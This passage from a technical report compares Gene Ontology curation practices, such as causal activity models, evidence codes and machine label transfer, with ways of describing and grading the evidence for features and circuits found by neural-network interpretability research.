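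About two thirds of the repeated descriptions still differed. The language fixes the grammar but allows any word in the slots, so nothing connects the category "clothing" with "garments". It also lacks GO's definitions, so the description "musician", for a feature that responds to names such as Taylor Swift, wrongly suggests that the word "guitarist" would activate it strongly.

Other researchers start from a vocabulary and train the autoencoder to fit it. *AlignSAE* (2025) ties features to six relations from an ontology. An ordinary autoencoder spread each of those relations over hundreds or thousands of features. *TaxoSAE* (2026) builds *is_a* relations into the features themselves, though its vocabularies have only three levels and at most 18 terms at the lowest. These methods make features easier to label by changing the features, whereas GO's editors can change only the terms. The results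 therefore provide little evidence of how well a vocabulary would fit the features of an ordinary dictionary.

### Three aspects for a feature

By analogy with GO, a feature's entry might have separate fields for what activates the feature, where it sits in the network and what it changes downstream. Current labels often mix these kinds of information. In McCann's data, "plural nouns" describes what activates a feature, while "promotes plural verbs" describes its effect on the output.

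*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly in texts about business and competition, but makes the model more likely to write about war. Both facts are needed to infer the feature's role, which is to promote phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Researchers compared methods of describing features and neurons, using about 12,000 of them from four language models. The usual method gives a language model texts that activate the feature. Two alternatives give it the words that the feature makes more or less likely in the output. To test a description of the input, the researchers had a language model write some sentences that should activate the feature and others that should not, then measured whether the first group activated it more. To test a description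 of the output, they strengthened the feature while the model was writing and asked another language model to pick the resulting text out of three sets.

Descriptions based on activating texts, the usual method, did better on the input test, while the two alternatives did better on the output test. For one group of features in Gemma-2, the usual method led to the right choice in the output test 49% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% for the alternatives and 33% by chance. For neurons in a version of Llama 3.1, the usual method scored 86% on the input test, and the alternatives scored 71% and 74%. Combining all three sources of information gave the best results on both tests in nearly every case. Having a language model merge the separate descriptions into one summary worked less well than the other ways of combining them that the researchers tried. These results are good evidence for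 recording activation and effect in separate fields.

GO's aspects correspond only partly to the properties of a feature. A molecular function is an activity, so its closest counterpart is a feature's direct effect. GO has no aspect for what activates a protein, and curators instead record activators in an extension to the label. A biological process usually involves many gene products, so it is more like a circuit than the downstream effect of one feature. Location is much easier to establish for a feature than for a protein, because the feature's identifier already specifies the layer.

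Four fields would therefore describe features better than three: activation, location, direct effect, and the circuits the feature belongs to. This scheme is inferred from GO's structure and Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

### Features that match no human concept

Feldhus and Kopf object that any fixed list of concepts may miss representations the network has learned for itself. Curators would then force unfamiliar features into familiar terms, and the catalogue would look more complete than it was.

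*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) searched 36 autoencoders for the feature that best covered each letter of the alphabet, which gave 936 cases. Only 5% of these features closely matched the human concept of a word or word fragment beginning with that letter. In 55% of cases, the feature covered almost all of the right words and fragments but was 2.7 times as broad as the concept. The feature for B also responded to "getBean" and "listBox". The autoencoders had learned something like "the letter near the start", though no simple description fitted exactly. A curator who chose "starts with B" from a list would have hidden the difference between the feature and the human concept.

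Free-text descriptions have the same problem. A language model that writes explanations also relies on human concepts, and it will usually produce a phrase even when no good one exists. In the study of letters, the usual scores did not show the mismatch.

The best reply to the objection is that GO gives curators options when no specific term fits. They can use a broader term, record at the top term that the function is unknown, or request a new term. If feature catalogues did the same, users could count the features that fit no existing term, which they cannot do when every feature has a plausible phrase. There is some evidence that broader terms can work for features, since TaxoSAE placed concepts absent from its training data under the more general term above them. Boggust and colleagues likewise expect to add to their language as researchers discover new kinds of feature behaviour.

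A catalogue could also keep the free-text explanation beside the chosen term, so a later curator can revise the choice. Matching explanations to terms automatically risks choosing the wrong meaning of a word. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) links concepts found in image networks to WordNet, a database of English words with *is_a* relations. If a concept has no listed synonyms, the method uses the word's most common meaning, so it could confuse a construction crane with the bird.

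New terms help only if many features can share them. If most features needed their own term, the vocabulary would grow almost as fast as the catalogue. GO can describe about 1.75 million gene products with fewer than 40,000 terms because related organisms have inherited the same functions. Nobody has shown that features repeat to a similar extent. Boggust and colleagues' survey suggests that a few grammatical forms can cover many features, but it did not determine the number of concepts.

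## Describing circuits as linked statements

A GO label describes one gene product at a time. If three enzymes all have the label for making the amino acid serine, a reader can't tell from the labels which acts first or what it passes to the next. GO's curators record these connections in *causal activity models*, or GO-CAMs.

### How a causal activity model works

Aleksander and colleagues describe the basic unit of a GO-CAM as one activity of one gene product, together with where it happens and the larger process it serves. Curators join these units with causal relations such as "negatively regulates". *The Gene Ontology resource* gives an example from the worm *C. elegans*, which uses an enzyme called PMK-1 to help defend its gut against bacteria. A second enzyme negatively regulates PMK-1, and so reduces the activity of a protein that controls genes further down the chain.

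Each link is a statement with a subject, a relation and an object, so software can follow a chain of links. *Semantic representation of neural circuit knowledge in Caenorhabditis elegans* describes the format as promising for circuits of nerve cells too.

One published GO-CAM covers serine production in the fruit fly. Animals make serine from 3-phosphoglycerate, which forms during the breakdown of sugar. In the textbook pathway, one enzyme oxidises this molecule, a second adds an amino group, and a third removes the phosphate, leaving serine. The GO-CAM diagram shows each activity as a rectangle labelled with its gene, and each small molecule as an oval. Lines of one colour run from a substrate to the activity that uses it, and lines of another colour from the activity to its product. A reader can therefore trace how the product of one step becomes the substrate of the next.

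Clicking on a rectangle opens the GO annotations behind it and their evidence. Every element of a GO-CAM has its own evidence, and a single statement can have several pieces. Suppose biologists had tested the third enzyme's function in flies but inferred the second enzyme's function from its human relative. A textbook diagram would draw both steps with the same arrow, whereas the GO-CAM would record that one function was tested and the other inferred.

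By July 2025 GO had 1,571 of these models, nearly five times as many as three years earlier, according to *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*. Trained curators build them by hand in the Noctua editor. The number of models is a poor measure of coverage because their sizes vary widely. The 907 human models include 1,606 gene products, while the 81 fission yeast models include 873. Some models may also be fragments. *Enrichment on steps, not genes, improves inference of differentially expressed pathways* used the July 2022 release and found only 142 finished models with at least three activities joined by two causal links.

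### What the joined yeast model revealed

Fission yeast is a single-celled fungus with about 5,000 protein-coding genes, and its database, PomBase, has gone furthest with GO-CAMs. *PomBase in 2026* (Carme, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 pathways with 1,296 gene products, more than a quarter of the yeast's proteins. The team of two curators and one developer has joined all the pathways into one "Mega Model" and hopes to model a whole cell within three years.

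The joined model exposed some contradictions. Several pathways appear to be the only way for the yeast to make a product it needs, so deleting any gene along them should kill the cell. Yet the yeast can live without some of these genes. Either another protein can do the same job, the cell has a second route, or the model is wrong. GO's staff treat these genes as good candidates for further experiments.

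Other gaps are activities that must exist but have not been matched to a protein. More than 40 years ago, geneticists detected allantoinase, an enzyme activity that helps break down nitrogen compounds, in fission yeast and attributed it to a gene they named *all1*. Nobody has located that gene in the genome. Carme and colleagues suggest one candidate, an unstudied protein from a family that includes many allantoinases.

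Most of the missing proteins are transporters. If one part of the cell makes a chemical and another part uses it, something usually has to carry it across the membrane between them. PomBase publishes a list of these missing activities with the substrate, product, location and pathway of each. A list of labels could not show such a gap, because an unidentified protein has no entry.

### Nodes, edges and interventions in a network

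A circuit in a neural network has a similar form, with parts of the network as nodes and flows of information as edges. Activation patching, which copies one node's activity from a clean run into a corrupted one, gives each node a score. With F as a measure of the behaviour, the effect of node k is:

effect of k = F(corrupted run with k's clean activity) − F(corrupted run)

In *ablation*, researchers remove a node or part of its activity and measure how much worse the network performs. This shows how much the node matters to the final output, but not what it computes or passes to the next node.

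The choice of nodes is also less settled in neural networks than in biology, where an enzyme is a physical object. *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and concepts in language models, found that autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons at isolating the variables a task depends on.

### Two explanations of the same network

Lan and colleagues argue for shared standards using two contradictory studies of a very small network that learned to combine permutations. A permutation here is a rearrangement of five objects, and there are 120 of them. Doing one permutation after another always gives the same result as some single permutation. The network receives two permutations and has to output that single permutation.

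There are 14,400 possible pairs. In the standard set-up, which *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) also uses, the network trains on a random 40% of them and is tested on the other 8,640. It first memorises the training pairs, and much later begins to answer the test pairs correctly.

The network has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron adds one number that depends on the first permutation to another that depends on the second. If the sum is negative, the neuron outputs zero. The network then uses the neurons' outputs to score all 120 possible answers.

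Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices, which are square grids of numbers. A *representation* assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying the matrices of two permutations gives the matrix of the combined permutation. In the simplest useful one, the sign representation, each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. In their account, the network looks up the matrices of its two inputs, multiplies them in the hidden layer, and compares the result with the matrix of every possible answer.

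Two representations, the sign and a four-dimensional one called "standard", accounted for nearly all of the variation in the input weights and 84.8% of the variation in the answer scores. The product matrices could also be recovered from the hidden layer. Ablating the standard product raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They found instead that most neurons took only a few distinct values, because the neurons sorted the permutations into sets called *cosets*. One coset contains every permutation that moves object 1 to place 5.

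A single neuron can test whether two permutations, applied one after the other, move object 1 to place 5. The first permutation moves object 1 to some middle place, and the second moves the object in one particular middle place to place 5. The neuron has a number for each middle place, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, for the first permutation, and the opposite numbers for the second. It adds the numbers for the two middle places. If the places are the same, the numbers cancel and the neuron stays off, so if it is active, object 1 has not gone to place 5. A second neuron, with the signs reversed, is active when the first one's sum is negative. With enough neurons for all 25 pairs of object and place, the network can identify every permutation.

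Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that did not fit this pattern, and accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one input's numbers cut accuracy to 0%, but reversing both inputs' numbers had no effect, as the cancellation account predicts. Letting neurons output the size of a negative sum instead of zero lowered the loss. Stander and colleagues argued that the matrix multiplication account did not predict this last result. They found no sign of matrix multiplication in the hidden layer, except for the sign representation, where it only means multiplying 1s and −1s.

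### How the third study reconciled them

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that both teams had described the individual neurons correctly. The matrices of the standard representation move points in four-dimensional space, and they shuffle one set of five evenly spaced points among themselves. A neuron's number for a permutation depends on where one of these points lands. The point can land in only five places, so the numbers are constant on cosets. They are also combinations of matrix entries, because the matrices move the point.

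Neither earlier account precisely described how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues found that a full circuit has a neuron for every pair of points, 25 in all, and proved that its sum gives the correct answer the highest score. This also explained why networks in the first study learned the standard representation more often than another of the same dimension. The other representation needs at least ten points, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

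They then tested how much each explanation explained, using a program that calculated from it a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without running every input. Across 100 trained networks, the minimum from the coset explanation was always 0%. The minimum from the new explanation averaged 50.4% and was at least 95% for 45 of the networks, and calculating it took about a third of the time needed to try all the inputs. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks. They also caution that a minimum of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation, because the program's assumptions may have been too pessimistic.

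Their most useful check for other researchers was a control in which they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this task has no cosets that a network could use. Yet reversing one sign again cut accuracy to 0%, reversing both left it above 99%, and the change to negative sums again lowered the loss. The interventions would therefore have worked as predicted even without a coset circuit.

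### What evidence for each link would have exposed

Lan and colleagues attribute the conflict to inconsistent methods. That seems only partly right, since both teams trained the same kind of network on the same task, and many of their measurements agree. We can locate the disagreement more easily if we split each explanation into links, as in a GO-CAM.

| Link | Chughtai and colleagues | Stander and colleagues |
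|---|---|---|
| Inputs set the neurons' numbers | Two representations account for nearly all variation in the input weights | Most neurons' numbers hardly vary within a coset |
| Neurons combine the two inputs | Worked out for the sign representation only | Worked out for an idealised neuron; the interventions don't rule out other methods |
| Neurons set the answer scores | Output weights match the predicted matrices, with support from ablation | Neurons for the same coset have similar output weights; the explanation omits a constant that the network adds to each score |

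The middle link is the weak point in both cases. Chughtai and colleagues wrote in an appendix that they expected larger matrices to work like the sign representation. An entry that listed the evidence for each link separately would therefore have shown from the start that this step was an extrapolation. In the same appendix, they noted clusters that corresponded to cosets but left open whether the clusters meant anything.

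Separate evidence would have helped less with the coset explanation. Interventions supported its middle link, and these look like strong evidence when no control has been run. An entry should therefore also list the rival explanations that a test could rule out. GO-CAMs have no field for this, and the suggestion is this report's own inference from the dispute. Lan and colleagues propose a system that traces each claim to the assumptions and experiments it depends on, though they don't base it on GO-CAMs.

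### When several circuits fit the same behaviour

The two accounts were compatible, so Wu and colleagues could reconcile them. Lan and colleagues summarise a harder problem raised by Méloux and colleagues (2025), which is that several different circuits may match the same behaviour equally well, so there may be no unique explanation. In related work, Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical inference, with a stated uncertainty and tests against explicit alternatives.

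If several circuits fit one network, the catalogue's curators have to choose between them or keep them all. Variation between networks is a different problem. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on the permutation task and found that they learned different representations, and different numbers of them, depending on the random seed. Curators can handle that variation by giving each network its own entry.

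Biology has at least a partial equivalent. *Genome-scale metabolic reconstructions of multiple Salmonella strains reveal serovar-specific metabolic traits* describes computer models of bacterial metabolism, 35 of which predicted, rightly or wrongly, that their strain could not grow. That prediction alone doesn't show whether the strain has an unknown alternative pathway, really needs an extra nutrient, or has errors in its DNA record.

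Biologists can often settle such a question by growing the strain or isolating the missing enzyme, because the rival explanations differ on which molecules exist. Rival descriptions of a circuit may include the same network weights and differ only in how they group them into parts. In that case, more measurements of the same behaviour would not help researchers choose between them. A catalogue could keep each circuit as a separate entry linked to its rivals, much as GO keeps both a positive and a NOT label when experimental results conflict.

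## Stating the evidence for each label

A GO-CAM can show separate evidence for each step of a pathway because GO requires evidence for every annotation. Labels for network features usually have much less evidence, and researchers have only recently proposed standards for them.

### The parts of a GO annotation

Attrill, Gaudet and colleagues (2019), in *Annotation of gene product function from high-throughput studies using the Gene Ontology*, give a typical example from the worm *C. elegans*. The object is the gene *air-2*, and the term is "protein serine/threonine kinase activity", the ability to attach phosphate groups to two kinds of amino acid in proteins. The reference is a research paper's number in PubMed, an index of biomedical literature. The evidence code is IDA, "inferred from direct assay", because the cited paper reports a test outside the cell in which the AIR-2 protein attached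 phosphate to another protein.

Many annotations also fill in a field called With/From, which names what else the inference relied on. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Inferred by Curator (IC)* illustrates this with the yeast gene *UGA3*. A paper provided evidence that the gene's protein helps control the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, a process called transcription. That enzyme works in the nucleus, so the curator added the label "nucleus" without any experiment on the protein's location. The With/From field for the nucleus label contains the identifier of the transcription label. If someone later withdraws the transcription label, a curator can see that the nucleus label has lost its support.

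The field can hold several identifiers. A comma between them means the inference needs all of them, while a vertical bar means any one is enough.

### Six groups of evidence codes

The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Guide to GO evidence codes* sorts about two dozen codes into six groups. The table lists one code from each group, plus a high-throughput code used for experiments that test many genes at once.

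| Group | Example code | What supports the label | Who reviews the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | IDA, direct assay | A test of the AIR-2 protein | A curator |
| Experimental, high-throughput | HDA, high-throughput direct assay | Fluorescent tags showing where thousands of yeast proteins are | Nobody individually; curators assess the method |
| Phylogenetic | IBA, biological ancestor | Experiments on related genes, placed on a family tree | Curators, twice |
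| Computational | ISS, sequence similarity | Resemblance to one gene with experimental evidence | A curator |
| Author statement | TAS, traceable author statement | A review article that cites the experiment | A curator |
| Curator statement | IC, inferred by curator | The transcription label of *UGA3* | A curator |
| Electronic | IEA, electronic annotation | A match to the sequence pattern of a protein family | Nobody individually; experts usually check the method |

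Some experimental codes mark more direct evidence of a gene's function than others. IMP (mutant phenotype) covers experiments that disable a gene, alter it or make the cell produce too much of its product. IEP (expression pattern) covers only when or where a gene is active. A gene that switches on during heat stress might protect the cell or merely respond to the damage. Aleksander and colleagues therefore warn that evidence from mutants or expression patterns can suggest a function without establishing it.

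GO added the high-throughput codes because a single large experiment can introduce hundreds of wrong labels. Attrill and colleagues describe a review of 298 papers that had each produced many annotations. Of these, 178 contained high-throughput data, and the reviewers deleted the data from 39 because it did not meet GO's standards. Biologists who use GO to interpret their own large experiments can also use the codes to exclude labels from the same kind of experiment, which might contain the same systematic errors.

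For a phylogenetic label, a curator looks at a family tree of genes with all the experimental annotations of its members and marks the branches where a function probably arose or disappeared. The genes descended from each branch inherit the result. Another code in this group, IKR (key residues), supports a NOT label when a protein lacks amino acids that the function requires.

Relying on an author's statement is risky because a paper about a mouse gene may cite an experiment done on the human version. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Traceable Author Statement (TAS)* recommends that curators find the original paper and annotate from that if they have time. Until 2006, curators could also use the TAS code for textbook knowledge, such as the role of the enzyme enolase in breaking down sugar. GO stopped this because nobody could trace such statements to a source.

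### Separating the evidence from the method of assertion

The IEA code means that a program attached the label. Unlike the other codes, it doesn't show what kind of evidence the program used, which could be a family pattern, a converted keyword or a related gene.

The Evidence and Conclusion Ontology (ECO) corrects this. GO's founders created it alongside the first evidence codes, and its editors began a thorough revision in late 2010. According to ECO's *about eco*, the editors defined evidence as information that supports an assertion. "Inferred from electronic annotation" did not fit that definition, so they renamed it "automatic assertion" and moved it to a new branch for methods of assertion.

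Nadendla, Jackson and colleagues (2021) explain in *ECO* that every type of evidence has two versions, one for labels that a person assigned after reviewing the evidence and one for labels that a program assigned. For example, a curator might study a result from BLAST, a program that searches for similar sequences, while another program might simply copy the label of the best match. Both use the same evidence, but ECO gives their labels different terms. By 2021 ECO had 1,941 terms, and 98.9% of Swiss-Prot proteins and 99.9% of TrEMBL proteins had annotations that used them.

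Much of this detail disappears when databases convert ECO terms into GO's short codes. For example, GO's software can infer some labels from links within the ontology, such as a process from a molecular function. ECO has separate terms for inferences from manual labels and inferences from automatic ones, but both become IEA in GO (Gene Ontology Consortium, 2016). A user who sees only that code can't tell whether a curator assessed the original label.

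The reference field restores some of the information that the evidence code leaves out. The code ISO, for example, covers labels copied between matching genes in different species. Aleksander and colleagues list one reference for labels that experts reviewed individually, another for labels where experts reviewed only the match between the genes, and a third for labels where a program made the match. Users therefore need both the code and the reference to tell how much review a label has had.

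### Why the codes are not a ranking

The Gene Ontology Consortium's guide for curators, *Guide to GO Evidence Codes*, says that the codes are "not statements of the quality of the annotation". Two direct assays can differ greatly in quality, depending on the technique and how well the researchers applied it.

Users often rank the codes anyway. TAIR's *GO Annotation Details*, a help page of the main database for the plant *Arabidopsis*, tells readers they can use codes to rank annotations and puts an enzyme assay above an electronic prediction. That is reasonable for those two labels if nothing else is known about them, but ranking by code is unreliable as a general rule. *NoGOA* cites a study that found labels from experiments and author statements more reliable overall than others. But another study found that, for molecular function, electronic labels were much more reliable than author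 statements with no traceable source, even though a curator had reviewed those statements.

Filters can have the same flaw. *ScGOclust*, a tool for comparing cell types between species, offers a "stringent" set of annotations that excludes phylogenetic labels on the grounds that they lack a direct link to experiments. Yet each of these labels traces back to experiments on related genes, and experts have reviewed it twice. The set also excludes labels based on expression patterns, which is easier to defend.

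The codes are most useful for keeping a test independent of the method being tested. *How far can you borrow?* examines how well GO labels copied from one species work in another. Many electronic labels are themselves copies, so checking against them would be circular. The researchers therefore accepted only labels with experimental codes, including the high-throughput ones, as the truth for each target species.

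They did not apply the same restriction to the labels they copied, because it would have left too few. Only 30 of the 111 source species had enough experimental labels to test the restriction, and even for those 30 it lowered the average similarity to the correct result from 0.68 to 0.42. A strict filter can therefore make an analysis worse even if it removes some wrong labels.

### Proposals for grading claims about networks

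Researchers who study neural networks have no standard codes of this kind. Recent proposals instead ask how strong a claim the evidence can justify.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates observation, intervention and counterfactual claims. Their example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. Let h be the activity at one layer and y the model's response, either refusal or compliance. An observation shows that the activity predicts refusal:

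p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

This justifies the claim that researchers can read refusal from the layer, but not that the layer causes it. An earlier layer might detect something else, such as violent vocabulary, that affects both. For an intervention, researchers set the activity to a chosen value h′ and compare the results:

p(y | do(h = h′)) against p(y)

A difference shows that changing this activity changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the activity is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new kinds of attack.

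A counterfactual claim is about a single case. For example, a model complied with a particular prompt but would have refused if its activity had been h′. Researchers can rerun a prompt exactly, which biologists can't do with a cell. But it is hard to know whether h′ differs from the original activity only in the intended concept. If sentiment and topic always vary together in the data, for instance, more of the same data won't separate them.

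Joshi and colleagues place automatic explanations at the level of observation. A good explanation predicts when a feature is active on new text. People often read it as naming the concept that the feature stands for, but Joshi and colleagues argue that this reading would require counterfactual evidence. Removing a circuit and measuring the effect counts as an intervention.

Lin and Liu (2026), in a different paper also titled *Position*, focus on the assumptions researchers leave unstated. For example, researchers who use activation patching to show that a component matters must assume that the copied activity doesn't switch on a parallel route that is normally inactive. Lin and Liu call this an identification assumption. In every paper that makes a causal claim, they want researchers to list these assumptions, give the evidence for each, state what would count against it, and explain how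 the conclusions would change if it failed.

They support this demand with two audits. In the first, one person coded ten well-known papers and searched their main texts. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a good test score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three more partly did so.

In the second audit, two coders assessed 30 papers. They again found no section on assumptions, and they judged that between 19 and 26 papers substituted a test score for an argument about causes, depending on how disagreements were settled. However, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract would rarely reveal whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so finding none adds little evidence that the papers lack one.

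The coders also agreed poorly on whether papers disclosed assumptions. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that the papers are unclear, but the coding rules may have been unclear too. The best evidence is therefore the smaller audit, for which they chose papers deliberately rather than at random. They acknowledge that neither audit shows how common the problem is.

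The website Mechanistic Validity goes further and gives each claim a grade. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* defines five tiers.

| Tier | Main requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise claim, a testable prediction and a measurement | An autoencoder feature active mainly on nouns |
| Causally suggestive | Removing the part changes the behaviour more than removing a random part of the same size | Most published circuits |
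| Mechanistically supported | The part can produce the behaviour alone, and removing it affects other behaviours much less | A GPT-2 circuit for "greater than" comparisons |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions find the same mechanism | Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns (the strongest candidate) |
| Validated | Researchers can explain every component within a stated scope, and a new numerical prediction has come true | A small network that learned modular addition |

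Two other verdicts are not part of this order. "Underdetermined" means that rival explanations fit the evidence about equally well, and "disconfirmed" means that the evidence contradicts the claim. The weakest of five types of validity limits a claim's tier, so a claim that rests on unreliable measurements remains "proposed" no matter how many experiments support it.

### Where the proposals disagree

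The proposals all treat a description based only on activating texts as weak evidence about what a feature does, but they differ on how far interventions can strengthen that evidence. Under Mechanistic Validity's scheme, enough well-controlled interventions can establish that a mechanism is specifically responsible for a behaviour. Joshi and colleagues would still object that such results may fit several mechanisms. Lin and Liu would want the assumptions behind each intervention to be listed, which the scheme doesn't require.

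The dispute over the permutation network supports the more cautious view, because the interventions that seemed to confirm the coset explanation gave the same results in networks that could not use cosets. Removing random parts of the original network would probably not have revealed the problem. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* does say that researchers need a control on a different task before they can interpret a score, and Wu and colleagues used that kind of control. Requiring it for every causal tier would reduce the disagreement.

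They also differ on whether to grade at all. Lan and colleagues want minimal guidelines that the research community revises over time, and they warn that a study may look rigorous merely because it passes a checklist. They think no audit system should be trusted until people have tested and refined it in practice. Mechanistic Validity already assigns tiers to published work. It rejects numerical scores such as 0.73 as falsely precise and asks for a written verdict that also names the strongest evidence, the weakest evidence, the next experiment needed and the scope of the claim.

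Users rank GO's evidence codes even though GO never meant them as a ranking, which suggests that many users would read only the tier. A tier can also go out of date. Mechanistic Validity cites a well-known GPT-2 circuit that seemed able to produce its behaviour alone when researchers replaced the rest of the network's activity with averages. When other researchers used activity from different inputs instead, the circuit's score fell below 0.50.

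A catalogue could avoid this by storing the type and result of each test and calculating a tier only when a user asks for one. The stored results would stay correct if the grading rules changed. This suggestion is an inference from the history of GO's codes and does not appear in any of these proposals.

### A Neuronpedia entry as an annotation record

Feature 19842 in one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B has the label "references to Gene Ontology (GO) terms" on Neuronpedia. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, wrote the label. The table arranges the entry as a GO-style record. Neuronpedia has no evidence codes, so the evidence descriptions are adapted from GO and ECO for this example.

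| Field | What the entry contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, a named dictionary of 32,768 features, index 19842 | A hash of the files and the random seed |
| Label | "References to Gene Ontology (GO) terms" | A definition |
| Reference | The explanation method, "oai_token-act-pair" | The date and exact instructions |
| Type of evidence | Activity on text (observation) | An explicit statement of this |
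| Method of assertion | Automatic, by GPT-4o mini | Any sign of human review |
| With/From | Nothing | The texts on which the label is based |
| Effect on output | Words the feature makes more or less likely | A label for this effect |
| Tests | Nothing | A score for the label and any result from an intervention |

A program wrote the label and the entry shows no review, so the nearest GO code would be IEA. That code would hide an important difference, because most electronic gene labels are based on similarity to other proteins, whereas this one presumably comes from measurements of the feature itself.

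ECO's structure suits the entry better. Its closest match is high-throughput expression pattern evidence, which shows when many genes are active, combined with automatic assertion. Evidence from switching the feature off or artificially strengthening it would resemble GO's mutant phenotype evidence, which covers both the loss and the overproduction of a gene's product.

The empty With/From field is the most serious gap. The entry gives the feature's activation density as 0.001%, and its display draws on 24,576 texts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. If the density refers to those texts, the feature was active on roughly 31 tokens. Yet the entry shows "No Known Activations" instead of any of those tokens, so a reader can't check the label against the evidence.

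The output words partly support the Gene Ontology label. The feature most strongly promotes "Ontology", followed by "GO" and "WEBPACK", which are level. "AspNetCore", another programming term, is close behind. These words would also fit a feature for ontologies in general, or one that mixes biology with computer code. The list is calculated from the network's weights, so it doesn't show what happens when the feature is active in a real text.

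The label reaches at most the level of observation on Joshi and colleagues' ladder. It might not even qualify as "proposed" on Mechanistic Validity's scale, because nobody has said what it covers. "References to GO terms" could mean identifiers such as GO:0005739, term names such as "mitochondrion", or only the phrase "Gene Ontology". The label makes no causal claim, so Lin and Liu's rules would not apply unless someone used the feature to explain why the model wrote about genes.

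A curator could first measure the feature's activity on new texts of four kinds: GO identifiers, GO term names without identifiers, passages about other ontologies, and the word "GO" in unrelated computer code. The curator could then switch the feature off in texts about the Gene Ontology and see whether this makes "Ontology" less likely than switching off another feature of similar strength does. Until someone runs these tests, the entry should mark both as "not done", so that nobody mistakes an empty field for a negative result.

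## Copying labels by machine and how errors spread

A program that labels a gene usually copies the label from a similar gene or from a family of related genes. This process, called *label transfer*, produced most of the labels in the large databases, and some ways of doing it are much safer than others.

### From the best match to the family tree

The simplest method is to give a new protein the label of its highest-scoring match in a search program such as BLAST. *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* (2005) tested this on 28,088 enzymes of known function. For each enzyme, the researchers hid the label and assigned the four-part enzyme code of its best match among the rest. Only 126 enzymes got the wrong code, an error rate of about 0.45%.

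The same study estimated how likely each label was to be right from the ten enzymes with the most similar pattern of matches. For 96% of the enzymes, the estimate was 100%, and 0.2% of those labels were wrong. This was half the error rate of the best-match method at the same coverage. Where the estimate was 70%, about 24% of the labels were wrong. The researchers suggest using such estimates to stop programs from passing on doubtful labels.

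Genome projects rarely have conditions as good as those in the test, where every enzyme belonged to exactly one functional class, each class had at least ten members, and the reference labels were assumed to be right. A newly sequenced protein may have no close relative that anyone has tested. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2002) warn in *Protein family classification and functional annotation* that the match may also cover only part of the protein. Many proteins consist of several *domains*, sections that recur in different combinations in other proteins. Two proteins can get a high similarity score because they share one domain, yet have quite different functions.

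InterPro2GO relies on protein families instead of single matches. The Gene Ontology (GO) Consortium describes it as the most comprehensive of GO's electronic methods. It uses *signatures*, which are statistical models of the sequence pattern shared by a group of related proteins. A curator links a GO term to a signature once, and every protein that matches the signature well enough gets the term. A mistake in that link affects all the matching proteins, but fixing the link corrects their labels the next time the program runs.

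Another electronic method translates UniProt's keywords and enzyme codes into GO terms. A wrong keyword in UniProt becomes a wrong label in GO, even though this method doesn't copy labels from one gene to another.

UniProt's rule system, UniRule, can require more than family membership before it labels a protein. Wu and colleagues give an example of such a rule from the Protein Information Resource (PIR), an American database group that later helped to found UniProt. The rule covers phosphorylase, an enzyme that breaks down stored sugars. The program first checks that a protein belongs to the right family, then looks for the short run of amino acids that holds a helper molecule the enzyme needs. It names the protein "phosphorylase", or "starch phosphorylase" if the organism is a plant, only if it finds both, so a relative that has lost the helper's binding site would not get the name. For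 animal proteins, the program also looks for a site where another enzyme attaches phosphate, and adds that to the entry.

GO also copies labels between *orthologs*, genes in different species that descend from a single gene in the species' last common ancestor. The safest pairs are one-to-one, meaning that neither gene has duplicated since the species separated. GO's guide to evidence codes describes the method as limited to these pairs, but the rule itself, in the Gene Ontology Consortium's *Automatic transfer of experimentally verified manual GO annotation data to orthologs* (2016), also allows one-to-many and many-to-many pairs if the two proteins are at least 40% identical. An obsolete rule from 2006 accepted only one-to-one and apparent one-to-one pairs. The newer rule labels more genes, but it copies labels across gene duplications, where function is most likely to have changed.

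GO's phylogenetic labels all trace back to experiments and take gene duplications into account. They come from the Phylogenetic Annotation using GO project (PAN-GO), whose curators mark gains and losses of function on a gene family's tree. If experiments have found an activity in the human, mouse and zebrafish versions of a gene, the curator marks a gain on the branch that leads to their common ancestor, and the untested frog gene inherits the label. If the gene also duplicated in an ancestor of some fish, and one copy lost the amino acids that the reaction requires, the curator marks a loss on that copy's branch. Its descendants then don't get the label, whereas a best-match search would probably have labelled both copies.

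By July 2025 the curators had worked through 11,036 of the 11,952 families with experimental annotations, according to *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*. Their trees cover 144 organisms. For other species, a program called TreeGrafter finds where a new protein fits on an existing tree and gives it the labels for that position. GO marks these labels as electronic.

UniProt gets some protein names from ProtNLM, a Google language model. The model learned from many named proteins at once, so nobody can trace a name it produces to a particular protein or to an experiment. UniProt marks these names as automatic and lists ProtNLM as their source, so users can ignore them.

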